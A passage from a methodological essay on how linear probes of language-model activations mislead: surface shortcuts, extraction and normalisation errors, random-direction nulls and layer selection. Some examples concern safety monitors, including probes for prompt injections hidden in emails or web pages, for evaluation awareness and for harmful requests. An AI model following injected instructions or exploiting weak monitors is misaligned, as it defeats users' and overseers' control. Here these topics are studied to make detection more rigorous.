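Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's ELMo task, using a probe with two hidden layers. The online code took 173 kilobits at the embedding layer, 96 at layer 1 and 115 at layer 2. A second method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 163, 85 and 103. Layer 1 has the shortest code under both methods, the opposite of the result from selectivity. The two results are compatible because selectivity compares how well a probe reads a tag with how well it memorises a word, while description length measures how much data or how complicated a probe is needed to read the tag. Anyone who claims that one layer represents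 parts of speech "better" should specify which of these they mean.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The probe was more accurate at layer 1 than at layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the code lengths for the two layers differed clearly with both seeds. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173.

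Neither measure shows whether the probe has found the right property. If every harmful request in a data set contained the word "bomb" and no harmless one did, the labels would take very few bits to transmit, even if the probe detected only that word.

### The embedding and the untrained network

The easiest test for such giveaways is to look at layer 0, the embedding. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026), a blog post about Google's small model Gemma 3 1B, describes a probe for positive and negative adjectives that classified all 48 test prompts correctly at this layer. None of the test adjectives appeared in the training prompts, but the embedding of "glorious" is close to that of "wonderful", so a probe that has learned one can classify the other. A control with shuffled labels did not reveal the problem, because shuffling tests whether a probe can fit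 noise, and this probe had found a real signal that was already in the embeddings.

Leung then combined the adjectives with negation, so that "not terrible" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Accuracy started at exactly 0.5 at layer 0, reached 0.88 at layer 5 and was perfect by layer 8. The chance result at layer 0 follows from the design. Leung averaged the vectors of all the tokens, so each word adds a fixed amount to a linear probe's score. "Not" would have to raise the score next to "terrible" and lower it next to "wonderful", which a fixed amount cannot do. Yet the averaged vector reflects both words from the start, and a non-linear probe might have been able to combine them. The rise is thus an example of easier access without new information. (The curve also dips from 0.64 to 0.56 at layer 3, but with 64 test prompts a difference of that size could easily be chance.)

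Averaging matters for this baseline because many studies store only the last token's vector. If every prompt ends in a full stop, that vector is the same, or nearly the same, for all of them at layer 0, and the probe scores 0.5 even if the prompts contain many words that reveal the label. Attention then moves information about those words to the full stop, and the curve rises as if the network were working something out. To rule this out, a researcher can train a probe on the average embedding of the whole prompt and plot its score as a horizontal line across the layer curve.

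A network with random weights is a stricter baseline because it also includes what the architecture does to the words without training. It still gives each word its own vector, and its blocks mix information between positions. Li and colleagues' linear probe identified 38.8% of parts of speech in the reset GPT-2 and 89.6% in the trained network. Always guessing the most common tag would have got 12.6%.

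The untrained ELMo scored far higher, 96.3%, at least partly because Hewitt and Liang kept its trained embeddings. "Untrained" can mean that only the layers above the embeddings were reset, which tests what the trained layers contribute, or that everything was reset, which tests what training contributes as a whole. Voita and Titov reset only the layers above the embeddings, used a larger data set, and found that encoding parts of speech took 273 kilobits at both layers of the untrained network. In the trained network, it took 209 at layer 1 and 252 at layer 2, so the change with depth must come from training.

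In an exploratory, unreviewed report, Maruyama and Pace tracked probes for harmful requests across 39 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B from its training. The mean difference between harmful and ordinary requests at layer 15 already had an AUC of about 0.9 or higher near the start of training, when the model could hardly have had a concept of harm. They suspected that the probe relied on a few words typical of harmful requests, so they had a language model rewrite the test prompts in a different vocabulary. The early AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose as training went on. A direction for the truth of statements about cities started with a much lower AUC even without rewriting, so the problem depends on the data set.

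Removing one superficial difference between the classes can introduce another. When Maruyama and Pace made harmless prompts by replacing the harmful content in harmful ones, the AUC near the start of training was close to chance, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Rephrasing the harmless prompts as well raised early AUCs again, presumably because the two classes now differed in sentence structure. Maruyama and Pace studied one layer over the course of training, but a researcher can do the same at every layer of a single untrained network. If the trained and untrained curves have the same shape, the shape does not reflect anything the network learned.

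### Surface shortcuts

Some cues that a probe can use aren't in the words. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that a language-model agent will read and follow them. In the preprint *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined probes meant to detect these injections in six open models. In the usual evaluation, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. The probes had a median AUC of 0.99 on this evaluation.

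Kale and Vishwanath then trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the length of the texts. Without access to the activations, it reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications that supplied the training data. Injections in this benchmark occur at predictable points and usually make the text longer.

For a fairer test, they compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. The probes' median AUC dropped to 0.87, and the seven-number classifier's fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. So the probes did detect something about the injection, but much less than an AUC of 0.99 suggests. At the default threshold, the probes raised false alarms on a median of 80% of the clean twins.

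Better training data removed most of the problem. Adding clean twins and harmless text in the format of an attack as negative examples raised the AUC against twins to 0.98 and cut false alarms on them to 17%. Examples that matched the attacks helped more than those that didn't. In a separate comparison, adding only twins cut false alarms from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%.

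These shortcuts also make it hard to compare layers. On held-out training data, the scores were close to 1.0 at most layers, so Kale and Vishwanath picked the nearly tied layer closest to the middle of the model. An AUC against clean twins leaves more room for the layers to differ.

Even a high score against twins does not show that the network computed anything about the injection. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a classifier on the word frequencies of the text the agent had just read. With the improved training data, it distinguished attacks from their twins at least as well as the probe did. An attack usually differs from its twin only in the injected text, and the words in that text may be enough to identify the attack, especially since the benchmark reuses attacker accounts.

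An obvious remedy is to subtract what a surface classifier achieves from the probe's accuracy at each layer. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, a single-author preprint, defines

excess separability at layer l = probe accuracy at layer l − surface accuracy

The aim is to find out whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The surface classifier uses the average embedding, short sequences of letters, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and how predictable each question is to a different language model.

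Braun's simulations show that this subtraction is unreliable. In artificial data with no effect, a test based on the highest excess across the layers gave a false positive 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features, and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With more features, the classifier had more weights to estimate from the same examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and the probe's excess over it grew.

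Subtracting the same baseline from every layer's accuracy doesn't affect comparisons between layers, because the baseline cancels out. The excess at layer 15 minus the excess at layer 3 equals the difference between the two accuracies. A surface difference that becomes easier to read in deeper layers could distort the comparison. In one of Braun's simulations, such a difference raised the false positive rate of a test based on the shape of the curve to 72%.

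Correcting for this requires a separate surface baseline at each layer. Braun obtains one by splitting questions the model has supposedly never seen into two groups that differ on the surface, and training probes to tell them apart. Subtracting the resulting curve reduced false positives in that simulation to 5%. However, the correction was too noisy on real models. In four tests on deliberately contaminated models, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the results Braun obtained by shuffling the labels. When Braun accounted for this, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. It is safer to match the two classes before training, as Kale and Vishwanath did, and to plot the surface classifier's score beside the layer curve without subtracting it.

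## Errors in extracting and scaling activations

Matched classes and careful baselines don't help if the researcher stored the wrong activations. Comparing layers makes sense only if the software returned the residual stream after each block, and if the vectors have comparable scales and come from the same kind of token. Mistakes here can change the shape of a layer curve, and some can reverse the sign of a score. They usually don't produce an error message, so researchers have to check for them.

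### The wrong vector

Many researchers extract activations with Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the returned hidden states as the output of each layer plus, optionally, the embedding, so a 12-layer model gives 13 vectors per token if the embedding is included. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen2.5 normalise the stream once more after the final block, just before predicting the next token, and this description does not say whether the last vector comes from before or after that step. A user asked about this for GPT-2 in a forum post, *Last layer hidden state*. Modular, which makes another library for running models, avoids the confusion by giving the two versions different names.

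In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a single-author preprint about models that overwrite a text's facts with their own, Yen (2026) checked the library's source code for Qwen2.5-7B and found that the last stored vector is normalised. The vectors' average length (norm) drops from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, the last layer. Layer 28 was also the only layer where Yen's probe beat random directions after a correction for testing many layers, and only against some kinds of random direction. The study's best result therefore comes from the only layer whose stored vector is not the plain residual stream.

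Qwen's normalisation changes each coordinate i of the vector as follows:

normalised h_i = g_i · h_i / r

Here r is the root mean square of the vector's coordinates, and g_i is a learned gain. Dividing by r changes only the vector's length, but the gains stretch some coordinates and shrink others, which can reverse the class difference along a fixed probe direction. Suppose the class difference after the last block is (2, 1) and the probe direction is (1, −1), so the positive examples score 2 − 1 = 1 higher on average. If the gains are 0.5 and 2, the class difference becomes (1, 2), leaving r aside, and the positive examples score 2 − 1 = 1 lower on average. A probe from layer 27 could therefore reverse at "layer 28" even if the last block added nothing to the stream.

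Other architectures lead to different extraction errors. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), also a single-author preprint, compares transformers with Mamba, a type of model that carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. A Mamba block returns its own output and the earlier stream separately, and the stream after the block is their sum. Storing only the earlier stream therefore gives a vector from one block too early. Jiang found that the distance between this vector and the correct one, divided by the length of the correct one, was 0.31 in the middle of the model and over 0.90 at both ends.

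The stream before a block and the stream after it differ by the block's output. At the ends of the model, a single block's output is almost as long as the whole stream, so being off by one layer matters most there. An off-by-one error is also easy to make with transformers because numbering conventions differ. Jiang counts blocks from 0, so "L11" is the last block of the 12-layer model Pythia-160M, but the same block is layer 12 if the embedding is counted as layer 0.

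Jiang had to abandon one analysis at that block because the probe had read the normalised vector from the library, while the intervention changed the block's unnormalised output. Jiang now captures the stream at every layer with a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever a block finishes, and makes all interventions at the same point.

A researcher can compare the hook's vectors with the library's. For the transformers discussed here, they should be identical at every layer except possibly the last. A researcher can also copy the last block's output for one prompt into the model's run on a second prompt, at the token where the model makes its prediction. Only the normalisation and the output step come after that block, so the model should now make exactly the prediction it made for the first prompt, as it did in Jiang's test on Mamba. Plotting the mean norm against depth takes little effort,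 and a sudden drop at the last layer is a warning sign.

### Norms that grow with depth

Each block adds a vector to the residual stream, so the stream's norm tends to grow with depth. This makes little difference to the blocks, which take a normalised copy as input, but it affects any measure that has the same units as the activations.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues give a clear example in their 2026 preprint, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers alone. They repeated the last two steps for ten generations, in three separate chains. To look for traces of the preference in each chain, they calculated the average difference in activations between the other two chains' owl-trained models and the original. They then measured how far each later copy in the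 chain had moved from the original in the direction of this difference.

The average movement grew nearly 700-fold, from +0.23 at layer 1 to +156.2 at layer 27, but Vo and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the growing norm. As a share of each layer's mean norm, the movement rose from 0.19 at layer 8 to 0.33 at layer 14 and 0.42 at layer 16, and was still 0.42 at layer 24, so the increase not due to the norm was over by the middle of the model.

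At layer 28 the movement falls to +108.4. The mean norm also falls, from 410.8 to 285.2, a ratio of 0.69. Yen's norms for the same model have the same ratio, so the final normalisation is the likely cause, although Vo and colleagues do not mention it. Dividing the movement by the norm removes the apparent drop, giving 0.38 at both layers 27 and 28.

If this explanation is right, it may also help account for a result that puzzled them. Adding the owl direction to the original model at layer 26 made it mention owls in 98% of its answers, compared with 51% at layer 27 and 8% at layer 28. The direction for layer 28 would have come from normalised vectors, while the steering presumably changed the unnormalised stream. This mismatch could explain only part of the decline, because the decline had already begun at layer 27.

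Growing norms do not affect the AUC, because multiplying all the scores at a layer by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged. They do affect the difference between class averages, which should be divided by the spread of the scores within each class, or at least by the layer's mean norm. Dividing by the mean norm shows how large the difference is compared with the whole vector, but not how well the classes separate, since most of the vector's length may lie in directions unrelated to the property.

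The strength of a steering intervention needs the same correction. Vo and colleagues scaled it to the activation norm at each layer. Their standard dose of 300 was 0.93 times the norm at layer 26. Because the norm grows by about half between layers 24 and 26, the same dose without scaling would have been about 1.4 times the norm at layer 24, and the two interventions would not have been comparable.

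Growing norms can also flip the sign of a probe weight. In the earlier example of a penalised probe, the weight on coordinate 2 changed from negative to positive as the penalty rose past 0.6, so it is positive at a penalty of 1. Suppose the activations at the next layer are the same but twice as long. Their variances and covariances are four times as large, so a penalty of 1 has only as much influence as a penalty of 0.25 had at the previous layer, and the weight becomes negative. To prevent this, a researcher can divide all the activations at each layer by their mean norm on the training set. This makes the penalty comparable between layers without changing the direction of any activation.

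### Weights from standardised features

It is more common to standardise each coordinate separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This also makes the penalty comparable between layers, but the probe's weights then apply to the standardised values. To get a direction in the original activations, each weight has to be divided by the standard deviation of its coordinate:

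raw weight = standardised weight / standard deviation

This gives exactly the same scores, up to a constant. But it also makes the weight large for any coordinate that hardly varies, as in this invented example:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 0.1 |
| Standardised weight | 1 | 0.2 |
| Raw weight | 0.1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of its contribution to the score | 1 | 0.2 |

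The raw direction (0.1, 2) points almost entirely along coordinate 2, but the scores depend mostly on coordinate 1. Removing this direction from the activations therefore leaves coordinate 1, and most of what the probe was using, almost unchanged. Cosine similarity between the raw directions of two layers can also mislead, because it mostly compares coordinates that contribute little to the scores.

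Jiang checks for this by measuring how much the activations vary along the probe direction and along random directions of the same length. If the coordinates in the example are uncorrelated, the variance is 0.26 along the probe direction and averages 50 along random ones. In most of Jiang's models, the variance along the probe direction was tens of times that along a random direction. The exception was a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters, which Jiang had fine-tuned to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. In that model, the ratio of the probe direction's variance to a random direction's averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4.

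Removing the probe direction from this Mamba model reduced its accuracy by only 0.02%. Removing a direction with so little variance would probably have had little effect whether or not the model needed the information, so the result does not show that the model could do without it. Jiang therefore draws no conclusion from removing a direction whose variance is less than three times that of a random one. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, but the ratio is easy to calculate and worth reporting for every layer.

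Converting the weights never changes the sign of a coefficient, because standard deviations are positive, but standardising the activations can change the sign of a score. Some software standardises each layer with that layer's own statistics, even when a researcher applies a probe from another layer. The same standardised weights then correspond to a different raw direction at each layer. If two coordinates both have standard deviations of 1 at the first layer, and of 2 and 0.5 at the second, standardising has the same effect as the gains of 0.5 and 2 in the normalisation example, where the order of the classes reversed. A researcher who finds a transfer reversal should check whether it remains when both layers use the first layer's standard deviations.

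### Which token

A layer curve also depends on which token's activations the researcher reads. Researchers often use the last token of the prompt, but the model also uses that position to predict the next token, and its activations may encode the property only at some layers, or at none. Averaging over all the tokens instead brings in more of the prompt's topic and style.

The choice made a large difference in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), which studies whether models register that someone is testing them. For each of six models, the paper builds a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in wording such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". The direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token. The paper then tests whether this direction separates real users' prompts from prompts in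 MASK, an honesty benchmark.

In Nemotron, a model with 49 billion parameters, the AUC at the last token was about 0.8 in the first few layers and close to 0.5 from then on. It is unclear how unusual this early peak is, because Heidari and colleagues place the peak for the other five models at middle-to-late depth in one passage and early-to-middle depth in another. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, the probe separated the two kinds of prompt from the middle layers on, but with an AUC of about 0.3. The last-token curve suggests that the distinction is lost after the first layers, but from the averaged curve it seems to be present in the middle layers with the opposite sign.

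Heidari and colleagues think the separation is real and that its sign depends on the benchmark. They had set the probe's threshold and orientation on mathematics and trivia questions, and with those settings the probe pointed the wrong way on MASK. If they are right, this is a contrast reversal and not evidence that the network reverses the property's direction with depth. They also suggest that Nemotron's training may have spread the signal over more tokens, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that averaging made the scores depend more on differences in topic, style and length between the MASK prompts and the user prompts.

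Training and testing a probe at different token positions also makes the result harder to interpret. Yen trained a probe at the last token of a prompt and applied it at the end of each claim the model wrote. Yen lists the effect of this change as an open question. The change could shift all the scores, or the model may represent the property differently while writing. Applying the probe at both positions in the same examples would show how much the position matters.

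Batching can cause activations to be read from the wrong token. Software often pads the shorter prompts in a batch to the length of the longest, and if it adds the padding at the end, the last position for the shorter prompts contains padding instead of the last word. Printing the token at the chosen position for a few dozen prompts will reveal the error.

### Duplicated start tokens

Many models are trained with a special token at the start of every text. The template that formats a conversation for a chat model may already include this token. If the researcher then passes the formatted text to the tokeniser with its default settings, the tokeniser adds a second one. Every later token shifts by one position and can attend to the extra token, which was not there in training. Code that selects a token by counting from the start then reads the token before the intended one.

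Yen made this mistake with a probe meant to detect claims in which Mistral-7B-Instruct had replaced a fact in the text with its own. With the duplicated token, the probe's AUC at layer 18 was 0.534 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59), no better than chance. After Yen removed the duplicate, the AUC and the layer chosen by the selection procedure changed, and the number of positive examples rose from 76 to 82. Yen does not interpret the corrected result because there were no random directions to compare it with, so the case shows only that the error can affect results.

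An earlier run of the same experiment gave an AUC of 0.397 on Mistral, which could easily have been mistaken for a reversal. Yen could not reproduce the result and withdrew it.

The damage from a duplicated start token is harder to recognise if only one of two data sets goes through the chat template. The extra token then creates a systematic difference between training and test examples, and its effect may vary with depth. Counting the start tokens in each data set's final token IDs is enough to find the error.

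## Chance, random directions and the choice of layer

Even if the activations are correct, a layer curve can cross 0.5 several times by chance. Yen's study of Qwen2.5-7B is a useful example because Yen compared the probe with random directions at every layer.

### A curve from 0.18 to 0.94

Fact-checking software often splits a text into single claims before checking each one. Yen tested whether a language model doing the splitting would replace facts in the text with ones it learned in training. Yen had Qwen write biographies of well-known people, changed a year in 176 of them, and told the model to split each into claims and correct any errors. In 4.3% of the claims, Qwen contradicted the biography with information from its training.

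Yen then tested whether a probe for ordinary conflicts between context and memory would detect these claims. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a collection of questions with passages in which a wrong answer of the same type replaces the right one. At each of the 21 layers from 8 to 28, Yen trained a logistic regression on 852 activations from passages with and without such a conflict. The main contrast is between 67 overwritten claims and faithful ones. A more closely matched contrast is between 108 claims that restore the original year and 62 that copy the altered year. The table gives the probe's AUC at some of the layers.

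| Layer | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten or faithful | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Original or altered year | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

On the main contrast, the curve crosses 0.5 seven times between layers 8 and 17 and then stays above it. Someone who saw only layers 8, 11, 18 and 28 might conclude that Qwen's lower layers represent the conflict in these claims with the opposite sign. This change of sign would be a contrast reversal, because the probe was trained on one data set and tested on another.

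### What random directions score

Yen scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions at each layer. At layer 28, the middle 95% of the random directions' AUCs on the matched contrast ranged from 0.09 to 0.91, and across all layers these 95% bands were 0.6 to 0.9 wide. The probe's AUCs at layers 8 and 11 were significantly below 0.5 according to their confidence intervals, but they are not evidence of an inversion because they fell inside the bands. They don't rule one out either, since only an extreme AUC would fall outside bands this wide.

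It may seem odd that a random direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions can separate two groups of claims at all. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a single-author preprint about probes for evaluation awareness, gives an approximate explanation. Take a random direction of length 1 in a space of n dimensions. The squared class difference along it is on average |Δμ|²/n, where |Δμ| is the length of the mean difference. The variance within each class is on average tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Dividing one by the other cancels n:

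d′² ≈ |Δμ|² / tr(Σ)

Here d′ is the typical separation of the classes along a random direction, in standard deviations. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a separation of d′ gives an AUC of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The class difference along a random direction is as likely to be negative as positive, so the AUCs spread out on both sides of 0.5.

If the ratio is 1, about 95% of random directions have AUCs between 0.08 and 0.92, close to what Yen found. If it is 0.04, the range is only 0.39 to 0.61. The range is therefore wide when the classes differ a lot compared with the variation within them, whatever the difference consists of. This is consistent with Yen's data, where probes trained directly on the claims reached AUCs of 0.96 or more at every layer on both contrasts, though Yen did not test this explanation. Noël offers the formula only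 as an order-of-magnitude guide. It predicted an average AUC of 0.57 for random directions (counting an AUC of 0.4 as 0.6), and the observed average was 0.60. However, the ratio differed eightfold between models, while their observed averages hardly differed.

The band can also be narrow. Heidari and colleagues scored real users' prompts and MASK prompts with ten random directions per layer in six models, and the AUCs stayed near 0.5 throughout. Ten draws give only a rough idea of the spread, but it was clearly much smaller than in Yen's data. The width therefore has to be measured for each data set and layer.

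Random directions can also produce scores that change smoothly from layer to layer. Neighbouring layers share most of their activations, and Noël measured a correlation of 0.89 between their probe directions. Suppose a series of random directions has the same correlation and the mean difference stays the same across layers. The class difference along these directions then changes sign from one layer to the next with a probability of arccos(0.89)/π, or about 15%. Over 28 layers, this gives about four sign changes, between which the scores can stay on the same side of 0.5 for several layers. A smooth curve that is below chance in the early layers and above it in the late ones can therefore come from directions unrelated to the property.

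### Why the confidence intervals were narrow

Yen's 95% interval for the AUC at layer 28 on the main contrast was 0.89 to 0.98. When Yen had the model redo all the claims five times with some randomness, the AUC at a given layer had a standard deviation of only 0.004 to 0.025. Both figures measure how much the AUC of *one* direction changes with the sample of claims. A fixed random direction also has a stable AUC, which may well be 0.2, so a researcher has to vary the direction to find out how unusual the probe's AUC is.

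Shuffling the labels of the test claims does not help, because it also keeps the direction fixed. Yen's shuffle test gave a p-value of 0.0005 on both contrasts, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles. With 108 claims in one group and 62 in the other, shuffled labels produce AUCs between about 0.41 and 0.59 at a single layer. If random directions spread as widely as a ratio of 1 implies, about three quarters of them would give AUCs outside this range and count as significant. The test shows that the two groups of claims differ along the direction, but not that training the probe on conflicts contributed to that difference.

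### Choosing a null

Random directions vary in how closely they resemble real probe directions. *SteerCheck* (2026), a paper on steering, uses three kinds. Isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere in the space and match the real direction only in length. The second kind is random within the eight leading principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. To make the third, the researcher takes the differences between paired examples, flips the sign of each at random and averages the results. This keeps the examples and the method of calculation but should remove the consistent link to the labels.

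However, some of the real direction can survive the sign flips. Averaging n differences with random signs typically leaves about 1/√n of the mean difference, in either the original or the opposite direction. This is 5% with 400 pairs but 25% with 16, so the null contains some signal and becomes harder to exceed. Shuffling labels is still sensible for testing whether the probe's performance comes from the labels, as long as the researcher retrains the probe after each shuffle.

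Researchers can also randomise the network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), sentiment probes on BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but none reliably beat probes on copies of BERT with new random weights.

### Twenty-one tests instead of one

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect. With 32 independent tests, one per layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. For Yen's 21 layers it would be 66%. Layers are correlated, so the true figures are lower, but they are still well above 5%.

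Holm's correction works whatever the correlation. It multiplies the smallest of 21 p-values by 21, the second smallest by 20 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value be smaller than the one before it. In Yen's comparison with isotropic directions, layer 18 had an uncorrected p-value of 0.046 on the main contrast, which Holm's correction raised to 0.93. Only layer 28 remained significant. Yen repeated the comparison with random directions that vary in the same way as the training activations, and again with directions that vary in the same way as the claims' activations. These are the corrected p-values for layer 28, each based on 2,000 directions:

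| How the random directions vary | Overwritten or faithful | Original or altered year |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in all directions | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Like the training activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Like the claims' activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

At layer 28, the probe therefore beats two of the three kinds of random direction. Yen's abstract mentions only two kinds and says that the probe beats one. Directions drawn to vary like the claims are the hardest to beat, partly because the claims' variation includes the difference between the groups. A researcher could reasonably prefer either of the other two kinds, but a result that depends on this choice is weak, especially at layer 28, the only layer where the stored vector has been through the final normalisation. Yen had decided in advance that the probe would have to beat the nulls at at least half of the layers, and it fell far short of that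 against random directions.

Correcting for many layers also requires many random draws. Yen compared the probe with 100 probes trained on shuffled labels, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. Correcting for 21 layers raises that to 0.21, so no result could have been significant at the 0.05 level. Reaching that level would take at least 419 draws.

Holm's correction is stricter than necessary if the layers are strongly correlated. A maximum-statistic test takes the correlation into account. For each null draw, the researcher computes the whole layer curve and records its largest distance from 0.5. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold for every layer. Each shuffle of the training labels must be the same at all layers so that the null curves are correlated across layers like the real one. If the null bands are much wider at some layers than at others, dividing each distance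 by that layer's null spread prevents the widest layers from setting the threshold for the rest.

### Runs of neighbouring layers

Brain researchers face the same problem with recordings at hundreds of successive time points, and many of them use cluster-based permutation tests. *Sustained posterior negativity (SPN) elicited by brief (20 ms) symmetrical stimuli*, a study of electrical brain responses to symmetrical patterns, gives a typical procedure. Adapted to layers, it goes as follows:

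1. Test each layer separately and mark those with p < 0.05.
2. Join neighbouring marked layers into clusters and add up the test statistics in each.
3. Shuffle the labels thousands of times, repeat steps 1 and 2, and record the largest sum each time.
4. Call a real cluster significant if its sum exceeds 95% of the recorded ones.

The test is good at detecting a moderate effect that extends over many layers. But Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) warn in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance…* that the edges of the cluster do not establish where the effect begins and ends. The test's null hypothesis is that the conditions do not differ anywhere. According to *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research*, a significant result justifies the statement "there is a significant difference between condition A and B", but not a statement that a significant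 cluster extends from one time point to another. *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)* explains that this is because the test does not control the rate of false alarms at individual time points.

The cluster's edges also depend on the threshold in step 1. If the test statistics at layers 10 to 16 are 1.2, 1.9, 2.3, 3.1, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.4, a threshold of 2.0 gives a cluster from layer 12 to layer 15, while a threshold of 1.8 gives one that starts at layer 11. The test therefore cannot establish that the effect emerges at layer 12.

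A reversal is even harder to support with a cluster test, because it requires both a run of layers below chance and a run above it. The test limits false positives only if there is no effect at any layer, so if one run is real, that guarantee no longer covers the other. It is better to choose an early and a late range of layers before looking at the results, then test the sign of the effect in each.

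### Picking the best layer

Many papers report only the layer with the highest score. If the researcher uses the test data to pick that layer, the score is too high even if the probe is useless. With ten positive and ten negative examples and useless probes at 32 independent layers, the highest AUC would be about 0.77 on average and the lowest about 0.23. Comparing the best layer with the worst would then suggest a large reversal. With 100 examples in each class, the two averages would still be 0.58 and 0.42.

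The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report the score on another. This removes the bias from the particular examples, but not the bias from trying many directions. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a mean-difference probe for texts that break a rule, using the small model Llama 3.2 1B. They chose the best of 17 layers on one part of the data and tested the probe there on another part. Random directions put through the same procedure had an average AUC of 0.71. A random direction that happens to separate the classes in one part of the data also tends to do so in the other, so holding out examples doesn't bring the average down to 0.5.

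Sadhu and colleagues therefore compare their probe's AUC of 0.95 with 0.71 instead of 0.5. In other published settings, on truthfulness and sentiment, choosing the layer raised the average for random directions from between 0.49 and 0.51 to between 0.50 and 0.65.

Studies of evaluation awareness often report the largest distance of the AUC from 0.5 at any layer. This score hides reversals, because an AUC of 0.69 at layer 20 and one of 0.31 at layer 5 both count as 0.19. Choosing the layer with the largest distance also inflates the score. Noël recalculated it for four Qwen2.5 models from a published study, using directions built from the same prompts with randomly flipped signs. These random directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the random directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with another.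 The study's released code contains both formats, with no record of which one produced the published results.

The correction does not always undo a finding. In a second study, with 15 models, the correlation between this score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after Noël subtracted what the choice of layer alone would yield. Noël could not run the stricter test with meaningless directions on that study.

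The position of the best layer is often less certain than its score. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the peak moved across 26% of the model's layers in the median case and 83% in the worst. A single best layer per model is therefore not enough to show that the peak lies deeper in larger models. Reporting how often each layer scores highest across the resamples would show whether there is a definite peak.

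The problem is most obvious when several layers are tied. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, the trained probe's direction reached an AUC of 1 by about layer 12 of 28, and the mean difference did so from about layer 18, so naming a best layer would mean little. A tie can also affect later experiments. Jiang trained small networks to track how deeply brackets are nested, and the probes were perfect at two to four consecutive layers. In a four-layer Mamba, the "best" layer was the third for some training runs and the fourth for others. Removing the probe direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other. This difference came from how the tie was broken, but in the averaged results it looked like variation between training runs. For every run, Jiang now takes the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum,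 which is an arbitrary but consistent rule.

The layer with the highest accuracy on the training task may not be the right one. In an earlier version of the analysis, Yen chose layer 20 because the probe was most accurate there on held-out NQ-Swap examples (0.88). But the probe's AUC on the matched contrast at that layer was only 0.63, well inside the null band. At layer 28, the matched AUC was 0.98, although accuracy on NQ-Swap was lower (0.82).

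### Scores below chance from data splitting

The held-out accuracy in that earlier analysis was also wrong, because of how Yen had split the data. NQ-Swap examples come in pairs that share a question and most of a passage, one with a conflict and one without. Yen had randomly assigned individual examples to the training and test sets, which separated many of the pairs. At layer 8, test accuracy was 0.244, far below chance. When Yen kept each pair together, it was 0.56.

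A separated pair misleads the probe because the test example has a near-copy in the training set with the *opposite* label. If the activations contain little information about conflict, the probe does best in training by remembering individual examples, and it then gives the test example its partner's label. Where the activations clearly reflect the conflict, the probe has less need to do this. A curve from such a split can therefore start below chance and rise above it without any inversion in the network. (The AUC of 0.22 on the claims at layer 8 has a different origin, since Yen had corrected the split by then.)

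Leave-one-out cross-validation can cause the same kind of error without any pairs. Researchers use this method for small data sets, training on all the examples but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for every example. For example, with ten positive and ten negative examples, a classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the more common class in its training set will have an accuracy of 0%. When a positive example is held out, the training set has nine positives and ten negatives, so the classifier wrongly predicts "negative", and when a negative example is held out, it wrongly predicts "positive".

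A logistic-regression probe with no useful information behaves similarly. It outputs a probability close to the share of positives in its training set, which is 9/19 when the held-out example is positive and 10/19 when it is negative. Every positive example then scores lower than every negative one, so the AUC is 0. The constants affect the ranking because each of the 20 scores comes from a different probe with its own constant.

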